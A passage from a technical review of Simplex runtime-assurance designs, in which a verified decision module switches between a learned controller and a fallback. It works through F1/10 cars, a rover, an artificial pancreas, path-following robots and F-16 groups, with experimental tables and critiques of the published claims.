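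The runs without Simplex also show how conservative the module is. In 20 runs at 0.5 m/s, it labelled between 8 and 12 per cent of the gap follower's commands unsafe, depending on the setting. At one command every 50 ms, that is about 2,500 commands. The car carried out all of them and never crashed. The researchers explain that the gap follower often gets close to walls and other cars because it heads for the widest opening. It then steers away in time, but the module's prediction doesn't allow for that.

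### Intervals in the car's model

The predictions so far treat the constants in the car's model as exact, but the motor may respond differently when the battery is low, and the tyres may grip less on a dusty floor. To include such differences, the researchers replace the model's differential equations with differential inclusions. A differential inclusion gives a set of permitted rates of change for each state and command, instead of a single rate, and the car may follow any rate in the set.

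With square brackets for intervals, the equations for speed and heading become

v̇ ∈ −[c_a]v + [c_a][c_m](u − [c_h]) + [d₁],
θ̇ ∈ v tan δ / (l_f + l_r) + [d₂].

The intervals for c_a, c_m and c_h cover errors in the measured constants. The disturbances d₁ and d₂ cover effects that the bicycle model omits, such as drag and friction. Adding these intervals and disturbances requires little change to the reachability program. Mixed face-lifting already uses the lowest and highest rate within each box, so the designer's function only has to return wider limits.

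Suppose the simulated car is driving steadily at 1 m/s and c_m could be 10 per cent higher or lower than its estimate. The target speed is then between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s. The car approaches this target gradually, so after one second it could be 5.6 cm ahead of or behind the position the exact model predicts.

The limits can also become wider than the uncertainty requires. Suppose c_a is also uncertain by 10 per cent. It appears in two terms of the speed equation, which cancel when the car is at its target speed, whatever the value of c_a. A program that bounds each term separately could use the lowest value of c_a in one and the highest in the other, and calculate that the car might accelerate or brake at 0.39 m/s². This is still a valid over-approximation, but it includes motions that no single value of c_a can produce. Rewriting the two terms as c_a(c_m(u − c_h) − v), so that c_a appears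 only once, avoids this problem.

### What uncertainty costs

The researchers ran more than 6,000 one-minute simulations to measure the effects of different kinds of uncertainty. For uncertainty in the model's parameters, they recorded how much of the time the camera network drove and the total area of the boxes in a prediction. They repeated the test with the car's exact position from the simulator and with a position estimated by a particle filter, which uses sensor readings to maintain many guesses about the car's position and heading.

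| Parameter uncertainty | Network's share, exact position | Total area, exact position | Network's share, estimated position | Total area, estimated position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 2.9 | 77% | 10.2 |
| 5% | 78% | 4.9 | 73% | 12.4 |
| 10% | 80% | 7.5 | 73% | 16.2 |
| 15% | 76% | 10.6 | 65% | 20.3 |
| 20% | 63% | 14.6 | 58% | 23.5 |
| 25% | 56% | 19.0 | 52% | 28.3 |
| 30% | 45% | 24.1 | 42% | 34.4 |
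| 35% | 39% | 30.8 | 33% | 40.5 |
| 40% | 37% | 39.4 | 18% | 591.9 |
| 45% | 38% | 47.7 | 2% | 2,443.2 |

(The areas are medians, in square metres if the program measures positions in metres.)

With an exact position, raising the uncertainty from zero to 15 per cent reduced the network's share of driving by only four percentage points, although the area of the boxes more than tripled. Presumably the simulated track was wide enough for the larger boxes. The network's share then fell by half between 15 and 35 per cent uncertainty and hardly changed after that.

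The growth in area is closer to quadratic than exponential, although the researchers call it exponential. Exponential growth would multiply the area by the same factor at every step, but when the position is known exactly, that factor falls from about 1.7 at the first step to 1.2 at the last. Quadratic growth would also fit the geometry, because uncertainty about speed stretches a box along the track and uncertainty about heading stretches it across. If both sides grow steadily with the uncertainty, the area grows roughly as the square of the uncertainty.

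An estimated position makes the boxes larger from the start. The module computes the reachable states from every guess in the particle filter, and the guesses differ in both position and heading. A heading error of 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees, moves the predicted position 5 cm sideways for every metre the car travels. On its own, the estimated position reduced the network's share only from 80 to 77 per cent. Combined with 45 per cent parameter uncertainty, it left the network driving less than 2 per cent of the time. (The researchers write that the fallback drove all the time beyond 40 per cent uncertainty, which is slightly more than their figures show.)

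The jump in area at 40 per cent is too large to reflect where the car could actually go. A car that stays below 1.5 m/s can't leave a square 3 m across within one second, yet the last total is more than 270 times the area of that square. The total counts overlapping boxes repeatedly and rises when the program uses shorter steps, so part of the jump may come from a larger number of boxes. The boxes may also include speeds the car can't reach. The network's share of driving is a more reliable measure of the effect of model uncertainty.

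Uncertainty about the opponents' positions and velocities had less effect. It made the opponents' reachable sets considerably larger, but this mattered only when an opponent was close. Opponents were rarely close, partly because the fallback kept control until the learned controller had proposed a long enough series of safe commands.

These experiments show how much each level of uncertainty reduces performance, but not which level the real car requires. Musau acknowledges that he chose the intervals without evidence about how the errors are distributed.

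### What a longer horizon costs

Making the look-ahead horizon much longer eliminated all collisions in later runs, but the fallback then drove much more often, though the paper gives no percentages.

When the model is uncertain, the area of positions a car could reach grows quickly with the length of the prediction. Suppose the car is driving at 1 m/s, its speed is uncertain by 10 per cent, and its turning rate is uncertain by 0.1 radians per second either way. After one second, its position could be off by 10 cm along the track and 5 cm across it. After two seconds, both errors could be 20 cm. The sideways error quadruples because the heading error grows with time. The area of possible positions, before adding the car's own size, is eight times as large after two seconds as after one.

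Even without uncertainty, the assumption that the car holds its command becomes more restrictive over time. A steering angle of 5 degrees at 1 m/s takes the car 38 cm sideways in two seconds, almost four times as far as in one.

A longer prediction also takes more computing time, because a two-second horizon has twice as many boxes as a one-second horizon with steps of the same length. At the computing speeds measured in the single-car simulations, the 25 ms budget would allow four passes instead of five. The final pass would use 12.5 ms steps instead of 6.25 ms steps, which would make the boxes slightly larger and false alarms more likely.

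In a race, this caution can stop a car from overtaking. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tests safety filters, which adjust or replace unsafe commands, in simulated F1TENTH races. A car whose filter was designed only to avoid collisions stayed stuck behind a slower opponent. When the filter also included the goal of passing and staying ahead, the car overtook repeatedly and kept the lead.

Part of the problem is that the module predicts forwards. It avoids every place the opponent might go according to its model, as if the car could not watch the opponent and react along the way. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the main alternative that Musau discusses, works backwards from the unsafe states. It finds all the states from which no controller could prevent a collision within the horizon, and it can account for the car and the opponent reacting to each other. This is usually less conservative, but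 it takes so much computation that designers often calculate the results in advance and store them in a table. Musau knew of no such method with a strict real-time guarantee.

Researchers have since used neural networks to approximate these results. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) trains a network on 20 tracks for F1TENTH cars driving at up to 10 m/s and tests it on three other tracks. The network covers collisions with the track's boundaries but not with opponents, and the computation runs on a laptop outside the car. Because the network only approximates the boundary between safe and unsafe states, a guarantee would also require a bound on its error.

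## Returning control to the learned controller: a rover and a path-following robot

After a Simplex system has switched to its fallback, it needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. Early systems had no such rule and kept the advanced controller disabled until a person turned it back on, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. This suited factory software upgrades, because a program with a bug should stay off until someone fixes it. But a neural network that makes occasional mistakes is still worth using the rest of the time, and a robot whose fallback only brakes can't reach its destination unless the network takes over again.

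### When to hand control back

A reverse switch hands control from the fallback back to the advanced controller. Switching back as soon as the decision module would accept the advanced controller's command can be safe, but it can also make the two controllers alternate rapidly.

In the simplified pendulum, the core region ends at x = 0.5 and the decision module switches at 0.427. If a faulty network that always pushes the wrong way at full strength takes over at x = 0.42, x reaches 0.493 after one control period of 0.05 s. The fallback needs three periods to bring x below 0.427, and then the network takes over again and the cycle repeats. Control switches between the two about ten times a second. The pendulum stays safe, but it shakes near the edge of the core region and the network does no useful work.

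Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* that alternating too quickly between two controllers can also destabilise a system that each controller stabilises on its own. In a Simplex system, the forward test still keeps the plant in recoverable states, so the likely result is a lasting oscillation rather than a crash.

One remedy is hysteresis, which uses a different threshold for switching in each direction, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum used thresholds of 1 and 0.1. If the simplified pendulum's module waits until x falls to 0.1, each recovery takes about 1.5 s, and even the faulty network needs another 0.26 s to push x back to 0.427. Control then switches about once a second. The drawback is that a network whose fault lasted only a single period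 also loses control for 1.5 s.

Another remedy is a dwell time, a minimum time a controller must stay in charge before the next switch. The F1/10 car's wait for 25 safe proposals in a row has a similar effect. A fixed dwell time is easy to implement, but it has to be long enough for the slowest recovery, so it is too long for most others.

A module can also look ahead. According to Phan and colleagues, *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, returns control only if the plant will stay safe for the next two periods whatever the advanced controller does. On the simplified pendulum, a rule like this would return control only once x is below 0.357. Phan and colleagues consider the rule conservative, because the network's next actions may be safe anyway.

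### Two conditions in the Neural Simplex Architecture

Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture has separate conditions for the two switches. Let s be the current state, a the network's command, f(s, a) the state one period later, and R the set of recoverable states. The forward switching condition, FSC(s, a), is the usual Simplex test and must be true whenever f(s, a) lies outside R.

For the reverse switch, the module simulates the network driving the plant for the next T periods. It returns control if the forward condition would stay false throughout:

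RSC(s₀) = ¬FSC(s₀, π(s₀)) ∧ ¬FSC(s₁, π(s₁)) ∧ … ∧ ¬FSC(s_T, π(s_T)).

π(s) is the network's command in state s, and each state results from applying that command in the previous state. A version that needs less computation returns control once the plant is far enough from the states in which the module would switch to the fallback. (The published formula measures the distance to the farthest such state, but the rule only makes sense with the nearest.) Phan and colleagues report that the system's behaviour depended little on the exact number of periods or the exact distance.

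They also write that the choice of reverse condition does not affect safety. This is true only if the first command after the handover is certain to be safe. Their rule requires that command to be safe, because it allows the reverse condition to hold only where the forward condition is false.

A later design is less careful on this point. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, use a neural network to control the voltage in a small local electricity grid. A function h is positive in the states they have proved recoverable, and the module returns control when

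h(x) ≥ mT |ḣ(x)|,

where T is the control period and ḣ is the rate at which h is changing. At that rate, h would stay non-negative for at least m periods. (A further condition keeps the grid away from its operating limits.) Damare and colleagues call the rule a heuristic. They considered a stricter one that would use the fastest possible change in h, but it might have kept the fallback in control for too long.

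The heuristic ignores the command the network is proposing, and the switching logic does not apply the forward test in the period when it returns control, so it could let one bad command through. Testing every command from the network, including the first after a handover, fixes this. Any reverse rule is then safe, because the proof by induction already covers switching controllers while the plant is in a recoverable state.

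### Retraining the network while the fallback drives

Returning control to the network makes more sense if it has learned from its mistake. The Neural Simplex Architecture therefore includes an adaptation module that retrains the network by reinforcement learning while the fallback controller is active.

During that time the network runs in shadow mode, which means it still outputs commands but the plant doesn't carry them out. For each command, the adaptation module simulates one period to predict the state it would have led to. The module stores the current state, the command, the predicted next state and a reward. The reward is a large negative number if the command would have triggered the forward condition, and otherwise depends on how well the command serves the task. Once per period, the module updates the network from a pool of these samples.

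Training the network to copy the fallback instead might have made it as slow and cautious as the fallback. Phan and colleagues found that retraining worked better when the pool started with the samples from the original training, when the module added random noise to the proposals, and when it also collected samples while the network was driving.

A separate experiment on a simulated pendulum supports the use of penalties. In one version, the fallback replaced each unrecoverable command during training, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network learned from its own bad command and a penalty, and the fallback ended the run safely. Each network trained for a million steps and then controlled the pendulum alone in 1,000 test runs of up to 500 steps. The networks trained on replacements gave an unrecoverable command in every run, after about 15 steps on average,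 while those trained with penalties completed every run. A likely reason is that a network trained only on safe commands has no examples of what to avoid.

### The rover

The main test used a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. The rover had a radius of 10 cm, a top speed of 0.8 m/s and 32 distance sensors around its edge. It could brake at 1.6 m/s², so it needed 0.2 m to stop from top speed. A state counted as recoverable if the rover could stop at least 0.2 m from every obstacle, plus 1 cm for anything that might stick out between two sensors' lines of sight. At top speed, the nearest obstacle therefore had to be at least 0.41 m away.

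The module required a distance of 0.81 m before it returned control to the network. At top speed, the rover covers the extra 0.4 m in five periods of 0.1 s, so the network could drive for at least four periods before the next override.

Under this condition, the fallback must do more than brake, because a rover that stays stopped 0.3 m from an obstacle never reaches the required distance of 0.81 m. The fallback stops the rover, turns it to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives it away until the network can take over. In a passage less than 1.6 m wide, the rover could not get far enough from both walls, so the fallback would have to drive it all the way through.

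Phan and colleagues started the rover from 10,000 random positions. The module overrode the network in 456 of these runs, and the fallback drove for 70,974 periods in total, with one update to the network in each. They then tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 other starting positions, ending a run whenever the forward condition became true. For comparison, they also continued the original training instead of retraining. The table shows how the 1,000 runs ended.

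| Training after the first 5 million steps | Override needed | Out of time | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 retraining updates | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| 71,000 more steps of original training | 108 | 224 | 668 |
| 1 million more steps of original training | 108 | 78 | 814 |
| 3 million more steps of original training | 78 | 43 | 879 |

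After retraining, 0.8 per cent of runs needed an override, down from 10 per cent, and more runs reached the target. Three million more steps of the original training helped much less. Phan and colleagues explain that retraining concentrates on states near the switching boundary, whereas the original training starts each run from a random position.

However, the comparison makes retraining look more efficient than it was, because it counts only updates. The adaptation module also stored a sample in every period while the network was driving. If the 10,000 runs lasted about 140 periods each, as the test runs did, retraining used about 1.4 million periods of new experience. That is nearly half as much as the longest extension of the original training, although the update counts in the table suggest about a fortieth. On a real rover, that would take almost 40 hours of driving. The obstacles also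 stayed in the same places throughout, so the figures show improvement only on a familiar course.

### The artificial pancreas

The other main test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. It should keep blood glucose between 4 and 11 mmol/L. Too much insulin can push glucose dangerously low, and a controller can't take back a dose, so the safest thing the fallback can do is turn off the pump.

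A state is recoverable here if glucose will stay above 4 mmol/L with the pump off. The module checks this by simulating the patient until glucose starts to rise again. The proof therefore covers only low glucose. With the pump off, glucose may rise above the upper limit, and only the network's reward discourages that.

Phan and colleagues deliberately stopped the network's original training early. During 10,000 runs with retraining, the module overrode the network in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none after that. They then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting states. It reached an unrecoverable state in every run before retraining and in none afterwards. Its average reward per run rose 2.9-fold, mostly because the runs lasted longer, while its reward per step rose by only about a quarter.

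These results are less informative than the rover's. Phan and colleagues started with a deliberately poor network and didn't compare the results with finishing its original training. They also list only 61 updates. If every period under the fallback produces an update, the 250 runs with overrides should have produced at least 250, and they don't explain the difference.

### Retraining and the safety proof

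Retraining does not affect the safety proof, which holds for any advanced controller. It also does not change the fallback, the set of recoverable states or the forward test. Retraining takes computing time, so engineers have to make sure it can't delay the decision module.

Retraining also doesn't prove anything about the network. The retrained rover still needed an override in eight of 1,000 runs, so it still needs the decision module. The network learns to avoid the boundary that the module calculates, and that boundary is correct only if the physical model is correct. If the model overestimates how well the rover brakes, retraining will not correct the error, because the simulated next states come from the same model.

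### A fixed dwell time on a Husky robot

Jäger and colleagues applied Simplex in 2025 to a Clearpath Husky, a four-wheeled robot that might deliver parcels. It had to follow a planned path along a pavement about 2 m wide, so they required it to stay within 1 m of the path. The learned controller was a neural network trained on recordings of three conventional controllers. The fallback controller used pure pursuit, which steers along an arc towards a point on the path a fixed distance ahead, here 1 m. It kept the speed to at most 0.5 m/s, half the robot's top speed.

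To find the recoverable states, Jäger and colleagues simulated the fallback controller from 11,907 combinations of distance from the path, heading and position along it. They ran each combination on 100 random paths, making 1,190,700 simulations. The robot counted as stabilised once it had stayed within 10 cm of the path for 1.5 s. When it started in the region they accepted as safe, it never strayed more than 0.681 m from the path.

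To avoid predicting the robot's motion online, they reduced this figure by 5 cm, the farthest the robot can travel in one 50 ms period. The module then only had to check whether the current state lay in the smaller region. The correction does not account for changes in the robot's heading, which can reach 0.025 radians in a period. The region also comes from samples, so it proves nothing about the states between them or about other paths.

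The dwell time was 12.45 s, the longest the fallback took to stabilise the robot from any state in the smaller region. At 0.5 m/s the robot covers 6.2 m in that time. One test track was a smooth curve. The other was a 70 m course with right-angled corners joined by straights of 7.5 and 10 m, so a single override could last for most of a straight.

Jäger and colleagues simulated each controller 30 times on each track. They also tested a network whose training they had stopped early, so that the module would have something to correct. The table gives the largest distance from the path and the average speed.

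| Controller | Curved track | Track with corners |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 0.202 m, 0.498 m/s | 0.539 m, 0.490 m/s |
| Trained network alone | 0.227 m, 0.544 m/s | 1.375 m, 0.730 m/s |
| Trained network with Simplex | 0.192 m, 0.543 m/s | 0.708 m, 0.492 m/s |
| Undertrained network alone | 2.875 m, 0.784 m/s | 2.753 m, 0.805 m/s |
| Undertrained network with Simplex | 0.589 m, 0.589 m/s | 0.936 m, 0.500 m/s |

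With Simplex, the robot always stayed within 1 m of the path, even when it used the undertrained network. Jäger and colleagues write that the largest deviation was less than 0.9 m, but their results include one of 0.936 m.

Both networks exceeded 0.681 m on the track with corners, although the offline simulations had suggested that the robot would never go that far. Jäger and colleagues attribute the 0.936 m to sharp turns that their reachability analysis had not covered. The robot stayed within its 1 m limit because of the margin above 0.681 m, but the analysis did not guarantee that this margin would be enough.

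The results also show a drawback of the long dwell time. On the curved track, the trained network with Simplex was 9 per cent faster than the fallback alone and stayed slightly closer to the path. On the track with corners, it was no faster than the fallback alone and strayed farther from the path. Jäger and colleagues suggest using an average dwell time, which allows some quick switches as long as the average interval between switches is long enough. They also drove the real robot with the undertrained network and Simplex, but published only a video of it.

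### Several fallbacks and a region for the path ahead

In 2026, Jäger and colleagues replaced the sampled region, the single fallback and the fixed dwell time. They used a custom-built robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s and kept the 1 m limit.

They now calculate the safe region in two stages. First, they find an ellipse around the ideal state (on the path and pointing along it) in which the fallback is certain to stabilise the robot for any path curvature within a stated range. They then divide that range into narrow bands and, for each band, apply offline reachability to one box of states at a time. A box is safe for a band if the fallback keeps the robot within 1 m of the path and brings it into the ellipse within 3.5 s. The calculation takes about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop and, unlike the 2025 simulations, covers every state in a box.

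The bands let the module build a safe region for the current context. A robot half a metre to the left of its path has less room to recover if the path bends right, away from the robot, than if it bends left. A single region for all paths has to allow for the worse bend. The new module uses the planned route to estimate the range of curvatures ahead and accepts only the states that are safe for every band in that range.

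This estimate must stay accurate for as long as a recovery might take. On the real robot, Jäger and colleagues fitted a circle to a long stretch of waypoints to filter out noise. They acknowledge that this can underestimate the curvature where a sharp turn begins. The module may therefore detect a sharp bend too late, even though the calculation covers sharp bends within its range.

The robot has two fallbacks, which drive at 1 m/s and 1.5 m/s. Both use a version of pure pursuit that slows down in bends. The module accepts a command from the network if the predicted state is safe for either fallback. After an override, the slower fallback can begin the recovery, and the faster one can take over when the robot enters the faster one's safe region. The module switches between fallbacks only if the new one has a shorter worst-case recovery time, so it can't keep alternating between them.

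Control returns to the network once the robot is inside the ellipse, or inside a slightly smaller one if the designer wants hysteresis. Jäger and colleagues argue that dwell time is unnecessary because the system is stable inside the ellipse however often it switches. Their calculation shows this only for the fallbacks, since nobody has proved that the network also moves the robot towards the path. In simulation, shrinking the ellipse by up to 20 per cent made no consistent difference. The safe region is much larger than the ellipse, so the two switching points are already far apart.

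### Injected faults and a network that imitates a driver

To test the module, Jäger and colleagues used a conventional controller as the advanced controller and made it steer the wrong way for a few seconds. They first ran four sets of 1,000 simulations, using the same equations as the offline calculation. The robot never went more than 0.982 m from the path, although the module looked only one control period ahead. With both fallbacks available, the module let the robot stray up to 0.706 m before intervening, compared with 0.601 m for the slower fallback alone and 0.656 m for the faster one.

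The one-period prediction failed in a more realistic simulator that included wheel slip and noisy sensors, where the robot strayed by up to 3.3 m. The real robot strayed further. The module did better when it assumed that the faulty command would continue for longer and tested the state at the end of that time. The table gives the real robot's largest deviation as it drove around circles of three sizes.

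| Prediction | Slower fallback | Faster fallback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

With a 0.5 s prediction, the robot broke the 1 m limit in three of 43 interventions with both fallbacks, but in none of 86 with only one. These numbers are small, but the second fallback, which in theory gave the network more freedom, also seems to have reduced the safety margin. Jäger and colleagues found that the violations occurred when the module switched directly to the faster fallback.

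Only the 0.75 s prediction kept the robot within 1 m in every setting. This margin was chosen by experiment and is not part of the proof. The offline calculation was thorough, but it used a model in which the wheels never slip and the motors respond instantly. Jäger and colleagues propose adding slip, delay and acceleration limits to the model so that designers would not have to tune the prediction by trial.

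The runtime check is fast because most of the computation happens offline. Over 81,749 decisions on the real robot, the check took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at most. The reachability computation on the F1/10 car took about 10 ms, though on a slower computer.

Finally, they let a neural network drive the robot along an urban test route. The network had learned by imitation (behavioural cloning) from recordings of a person driving the robot. The module's look-ahead time was 0.6 s. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path, and the module intervened about once per run, for 1.05 s at most. (These figures exclude interventions at the start and end of the route, which Jäger and colleagues attribute to breaks in the planned path.) The network therefore drove almost all the time, unlike the learned controller on the Husky's track with corners. The test shows that the module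 rarely interrupted the network, but not whether it prevented any violation, because the robot never came close to the 1 m limit and the researchers report no runs of the network alone.

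## Checking an unproved fallback at runtime: robot teams and F-16 groups

The fallbacks on Jäger and colleagues' robot follow a simple steering rule, so the researchers could analyse them before the robot drove. Many good fallbacks are too complex to analyse in advance. A fallback that keeps a dozen robots apart may have to solve a large optimisation problem in every control period, and it is hard to prove that the solver will always find a safe answer. Other fallbacks are neural networks. Musau and colleagues used an unproved fallback on the F1/10 car, so they had no safety guarantee.

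Bak, by then at Stony Brook University, and his colleagues found a way to keep the guarantee even when the fallback is unproved or wrong. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) outlines the design. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under computer control.) *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* (Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) gives the proof and extends the design. It is called "black-box" because the decision module needs no information about how either controller works.

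### A plan in reserve

The fallback in this design proposes a whole plan, which is a list of commands for the coming control periods. Each period goes as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback proposes a plan that begins with this command and then tries to bring the plant to a state where it is easy to keep safe.
3. The decision module predicts the plant's motion under the plan. If the plan is permanently safe, the module stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise, it keeps the old plan.
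4. The plant carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the module removes that command from the list.

A plan is permanently safe if the plant stays safe while following the plan and then repeating its last command forever. A car's plan could end with the car parked at the side of the road, and a drone's plan could end with a landing.

Suppose a car is driving at 1.5 m/s, 0.6 m from a wall. Its brakes decelerate it at 3 m/s², and its control period is 0.1 s. The advanced controller commands the car to coast for one period, and the fallback then brakes fully until the car stops. This plan needs 0.15 m for coasting and 0.375 m for braking, a total of 0.525 m, so the module accepts it and the car coasts.

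One period later, the gap is 0.45 m and the advanced controller again commands the car to coast. The new plan would need 0.525 m, so the module rejects it and carries out the first braking command of the stored plan. It would do the same if the fallback had returned a command to accelerate, or had crashed and returned nothing.

After three periods of braking, the car is moving at 0.6 m/s, 13.5 cm from the wall. A plan that begins with coasting now needs 12 cm, so the module accepts it and the advanced controller drives again. The design has no separate rule for switching back to it.

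The pendulum's module also relied on an earlier proof after a rejection, but it needed a core region that engineers had proved invariant under the fallback. Black-Box Simplex belongs to what Hobbs and colleagues describe as another school of thought, which assumes nothing about the backup controller and in which the system can always return to the last trajectory computed to be safe. Checking a plan is easier than proving a controller safe because the check covers one list of commands from the current state, while the proof has to cover every state in which the controller might take over.

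### The safety proof

The proof shows that, at the start of every period, following the stored plan from the current state is permanently safe.

Engineers supply the first plan, so the claim holds at the start. Suppose it holds in some later period. If the module accepts a new plan, that plan passed the check, so it is permanently safe from x. If the module rejects the new plan, it keeps the old one, which is permanently safe by assumption. Either way, the plant carries out the first command and reaches a safe state. The rest of the plan is permanently safe from that state because the check covered the motion that follows. If disturbances affect the plant, the check must cover every disturbance the model allows.

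The proof makes no assumption about either controller, but performance depends on both. Sheikhi and colleagues prove that the advanced controller always drives under three conditions:

- Each of its commands leads to a state from which some permanently safe plan exists.
- The fallback always finds a permanently safe plan that begins with the proposed command, if there is one.
- The module accepts every permanently safe plan.

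A poor fallback therefore causes needless overrides but not accidents.

### Robots crossing a circle

In the first case study, simulated robots start at rest, evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of 10 (the paper gives no unit of length). Each has to reach the opposite point on the circle, so they all head for the centre. Two robots count as colliding if they come within 1.7 of each other.

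Each robot is a point with position p and velocity v, and its command is an acceleration a. The control period is 0.3 s, so

p(k+1) = p(k) + 0.3 v(k),
v(k+1) = v(k) + 0.3 a(k).

The speed limit is 2 and the acceleration limit is 1.5.

Both controllers use model-predictive control. In every period, a central program plans for all the robots together, searching for the commands with the lowest predicted penalty over the next ten periods. The advanced controller penalises robots for being close to one another or far from their targets. The fallback also penalises closeness, but it replaces the target penalty with one for not heading straight out of the circle. The solver can miss the best commands, and the researchers limited its iterations to make unsafe commands more likely.

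A plan consists of the advanced controller's command, ten commands from the fallback and a final acceleration of zero. The module accepts it if all robots stay at least 1.7 apart at every step and the straight paths they would then follow do not cross.

In a run with seven robots, the fallback proposed a plan at step 11 that would have made two robots' paths cross. The module rejected it and used the plan from the previous period. The researchers kept the advanced controller switched off from then on, and that earlier plan took all seven robots safely out of the circle. In a run with 12 robots, the module rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724.

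### Overriding only some of the robots

A rejection makes every robot follow the stored plan, even if only two are in danger. In crowded runs, the fallback pushes all the robots outwards, the advanced controller regains control and sends them back in, and the module soon overrides it again. Sheikhi and colleagues compare this to a livelock, in which a system stays active without making progress. The safety proof doesn't rule out this repeated switching. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) identifies endless switching between two controllers as the main obstacle to proving that a Simplex system finishes its task, and gives two ways to design a system that does finish.

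Sheikhi and colleagues reduce the problem with command blending. When a new plan fails the check, the module replaces one robot's commands with those from the stored plan and checks the mixture. If the mixture fails too, the module replaces another robot's commands, and so on. In the worst case, every robot ends up with its stored commands, which are already known to be safe. The module stores a mixture only if it passes the usual check, so the safety proof still applies.

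The table gives the percentage of robots that reached their targets, or came very close, within 200 steps (60 s).

| Robots | Without blending | With blending |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 14 | 0% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 80% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

The successful run with 12 robots was therefore unusual if these experiments used the same settings. Sheikhi and colleagues write that they repeated each experiment 20 times, but the averages and standard deviations without blending fit 12 runs, with five complete successes for 11 robots and one for 12 robots. Even with 12 runs, the difference that blending makes is far too large to be due to chance. Blending takes more computing time, since the module may have to check a plan once for every robot.

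### Groups of F-16s

The other case study uses a detailed simulation of the F-16 fighter, with 16 variables per aircraft, including position, rotation, speed and engine lag. The aircraft start evenly spaced around a circle, flying towards its centre at 807 ft/s and an altitude of 1,000 ft. The advanced controller sends each to a waypoint beyond the opposite side, so without intervention they would collide in the middle. The control period is 2 s.

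The fallback is a set of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original system used a lookup table of hundreds of gigabytes, which the networks compress with some loss of accuracy. For each pair of aircraft, the networks output either no action or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

There are good reasons not to trust this fallback. Engineers designed and analysed ACAS Xu mainly for encounters between two aircraft, and the researchers extended it to groups by having each aircraft run the networks against every other aircraft. The intended turning rates are 1.5 and 3 degrees per second, but an F-16 has to roll before it starts to turn. Mehmood and colleagues call the networks unsafe because they are only a compressed version of the table. Compression alone doesn't prove that the networks are unsafe, but the simulations show dangerous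 behaviour.

To make a plan, the fallback simulates the flight, running the networks repeatedly until the simulation reaches a suitable end state. The module checks that no aircraft stalls or otherwise leaves the limits of the model, and that all aircraft keep the required distance apart. For the last several seconds of the plan, every aircraft must be banking at less than 15 degrees and every pair must be moving apart. In the first stored plan, all the aircraft circle clockwise forever.

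The table gives the smallest horizontal distance between any two aircraft. The required distance was 1,500 ft, and less than 500 ft counts as a near mid-air collision.

| Aircraft | Diameter of circle | Networks alone | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 7 | 70,000 ft | 277 ft | requirement met |
| 15 | 90,000 ft | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

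With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone caused much longer detours. The networks turn an aircraft whenever they detect a possible conflict, while Black-Box Simplex lets it continue as long as a safe plan remains. With seven and 15 aircraft, the group flew in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

The researchers also ran the seven-aircraft case with required distances of 1,000 and 500 ft, and the aircraft avoided collisions each time. They only had to change one number in the decision module. Changing the distance in the networks would have required recomputing the original table and retraining the networks.

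These are individual demonstrations with symmetrical starting positions, and the researchers don't report how often the module rejected the aircraft's plans. The demonstrations do show how a fallback can be useful without being right every time, because a bad plan never replaces a good one.

### What the check still needs

The proof requires a permanently safe plan before the system starts. This was easy in both case studies because the robots began at rest and the aircraft began far apart. It would be harder if another aircraft joined mid-flight. The stored plan would not include the newcomer, so the module would need a safe plan for the enlarged group before the newcomer came close. If an aircraft does not follow the module's commands, the model also has to include its possible movements, as with the F1/10 car's opponents.

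Each plan also has to end in a condition that really is permanently safe. The published test for the robots doesn't ensure this. Two robots that approach each other on parallel paths 1 unit apart pass the test because their paths never cross, but they will come closer than 1.7. A sufficient test is that no pair is getting closer at the end of the plan:

(p_i − p_j) · (v_i − v_j) ≥ 0.

Two robots that satisfy this condition and keep constant velocities will never get closer to each other. The aircraft test is of this kind, but it assumes that the aircraft then fly straight. An F-16 that kept banking at 15 degrees at this speed would turn by about 0.6 degrees per second. The robots' fallback drives them outwards, so its plans may seldom end with two robots approaching each other, but the module is supposed to reject unsafe plans from any fallback.

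The prediction also has to match the real machine. The robots' model checks distances only every 0.3 s, so two robots passing at full speed can be 1.7 apart at two successive checks but 1.59 apart in between. Uncertainty also increases the distance robots must keep, because a stored plan is a fixed list of commands that doesn't correct errors along the way. Sheikhi and colleagues consider robots whose measured positions and velocities are each wrong by up to 0.1. By the end of a 3.6-second plan, a robot's position could be wrong by up to 0.46, so two robots need up to 0.92 more distance between them.

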